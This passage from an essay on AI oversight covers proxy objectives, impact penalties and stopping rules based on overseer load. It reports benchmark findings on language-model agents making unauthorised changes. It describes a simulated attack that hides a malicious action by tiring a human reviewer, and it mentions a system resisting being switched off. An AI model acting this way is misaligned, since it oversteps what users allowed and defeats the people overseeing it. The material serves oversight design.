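Proposition 5 removes this limitation by adding revision. Each time, the overseer puts only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the objective, and the system holds the rest constant. It may seem odd to include the attribute that matters least, but this allows the system to take resources from it, and the objective counts the loss. If the system finishes each round before the next revision, the service reaches the best state in four rounds:

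| Round | Attributes in the objective | State at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (2, 3, 6, 7) | 18 |
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | (5.24, 3, 6, 5.24) | 19.49 |
| 2 | Engagement quality, diversity | (5.24, 4.74, 4.74, 5.24) | 19.97 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement quality | (5, 5, 4.74, 5.24) | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Whenever two attributes differ in sensitivity, the system can raise utility by moving resources from the less sensitive one to the more sensitive one. It can therefore settle only when all the sensitivities are equal. Under the model's assumptions about diminishing benefits and rising costs, no possible state is better than this one.

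The objective never contains more than two attributes, but someone still has to find them before each round, and with 100 attributes that review takes 3 hours 20 minutes. Neth objects, much as a NeurIPS reviewer did, that people who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy.

The objection is right about finding the exact pair, but a mistake in the ranking would do little harm. By Proposition 2, any gain in the proxy objective is a real gain as long as the system holds everything else constant. An overseer who chose the third most sensitive attribute instead of the first would usually make slower progress without making anything worse. The method therefore depends much more on the system holding everything else constant than on the overseer ranking attributes accurately.

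It is doubtful that a system can show that restraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that avoiding effects on "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes" is difficult, and they expect the idea to remain hard to implement robustly. They add that combining restraint with revision requires the assumptions of both methods, and that each method's assumptions are hard to meet.

Researchers have tried to approximate it by penalising side effects. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) treats writing an objective as a repeated game, in which the system should limit the damage between revisions. Its method penalises actions that substantially change the system's ability to achieve a set of other objectives. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on this method, justifies it on the grounds that an action that greatly affects many other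 objectives probably affects the true one too. But a system could let diversity fall while remaining able to restore it, so the overseer would still have to notice the decline and ask for diversity back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, judged that such penalties seemed promising for some side effects but faced important challenges.

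Recent language models sometimes make changes the user has not authorised, even in simple office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Models made unauthorised changes, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer's email, in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these cases came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked first. When requests were clear, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

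The rate of unauthorised changes was about twice as high when a task involved linked items or several tools. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to hold attributes constant, since attributes that compete for resources are also linked. But the rate ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent across models, so restraint can improve. The benchmark did not measure whether the unauthorised changes did any harm.

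It could detect these changes because it recorded them all and compared them with a list of permitted changes. An overseer could do the same for files and messages and look only at the exceptions. Logs don't record attributes such as community well-being, so an overseer may not notice a decline in one until someone runs a survey.

Undoing changes afterwards is a partial substitute. *Planarian* (2026) argues that recovering from an agent's mistakes requires managing remote as well as local state. But restoring a database doesn't recall an email that has already been sent. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects that people outside the workspace could see.

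### Stopping the system at a set load

Whichever of these methods an organisation uses, the work may still become too much for the overseer. The organisation can prepare by setting a limit on the load in advance and giving someone the authority to stop the system when the load reaches it, as a plant can set a rule for shutting down. The mixed schedule of 10 hourly and 90 weekly checks takes 41 per cent of the overseer's time. With a limit of 70 per cent, the overseer could move eight weekly attributes to hourly checks. A ninth would take the load just past the limit, and the system would have to stop until someone reduced the work.

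Such a rule lets people act before harm is visible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", in which agents do more than people can properly review, can be under way long before a specific failure gets through. Overdue checks should show up before such a failure does.

An organisation can't work out the review load from a system's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. Over 1,000 tasks, that is a difference of 96 reviews, or more than three hours at two minutes each. The organisation should recalculate the load whenever it changes the system, even if the new system seems equally good.

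An overseer can stay below a utilisation limit by rushing checks, so a sudden fall in the time per check is a warning sign. Another warning sign is that a manager raises the limit each time the overseer reaches it.

Someone could also overload the overseer on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones, with a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When it sent only 26 per cent, the attack failed with fewer than about 100 routine actions. A rule that stopped the system after 25 reviews would block the attack in this model, but it would let anyone who can generate enough requests shut the system down.

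Neth discusses a different stopping rule, switching the system off when things seem to be getting worse overall. This takes one judgement instead of 100, and the overseer doesn't have to know which attribute is declining. But the harm may be delayed or involve something nobody can measure, and a decline may have nothing to do with the system. A load limit avoids these difficulties because it depends only on the overseer's time, but for the same reason it can't detect harm from a system that takes little time to review. An organisation could sensibly use both rules, though neither works if the system resists being switched off.

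Stopping the system must also leave the organisation with something usable. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world stays as it is when the overseer turns the system off, but a real recommendation service still has to show its users something. In their example, the service starts from a chronological or random ranking, and either could serve as the fallback. Without a fallback, an overseer with the authority to stop the service may be too reluctant to do so.
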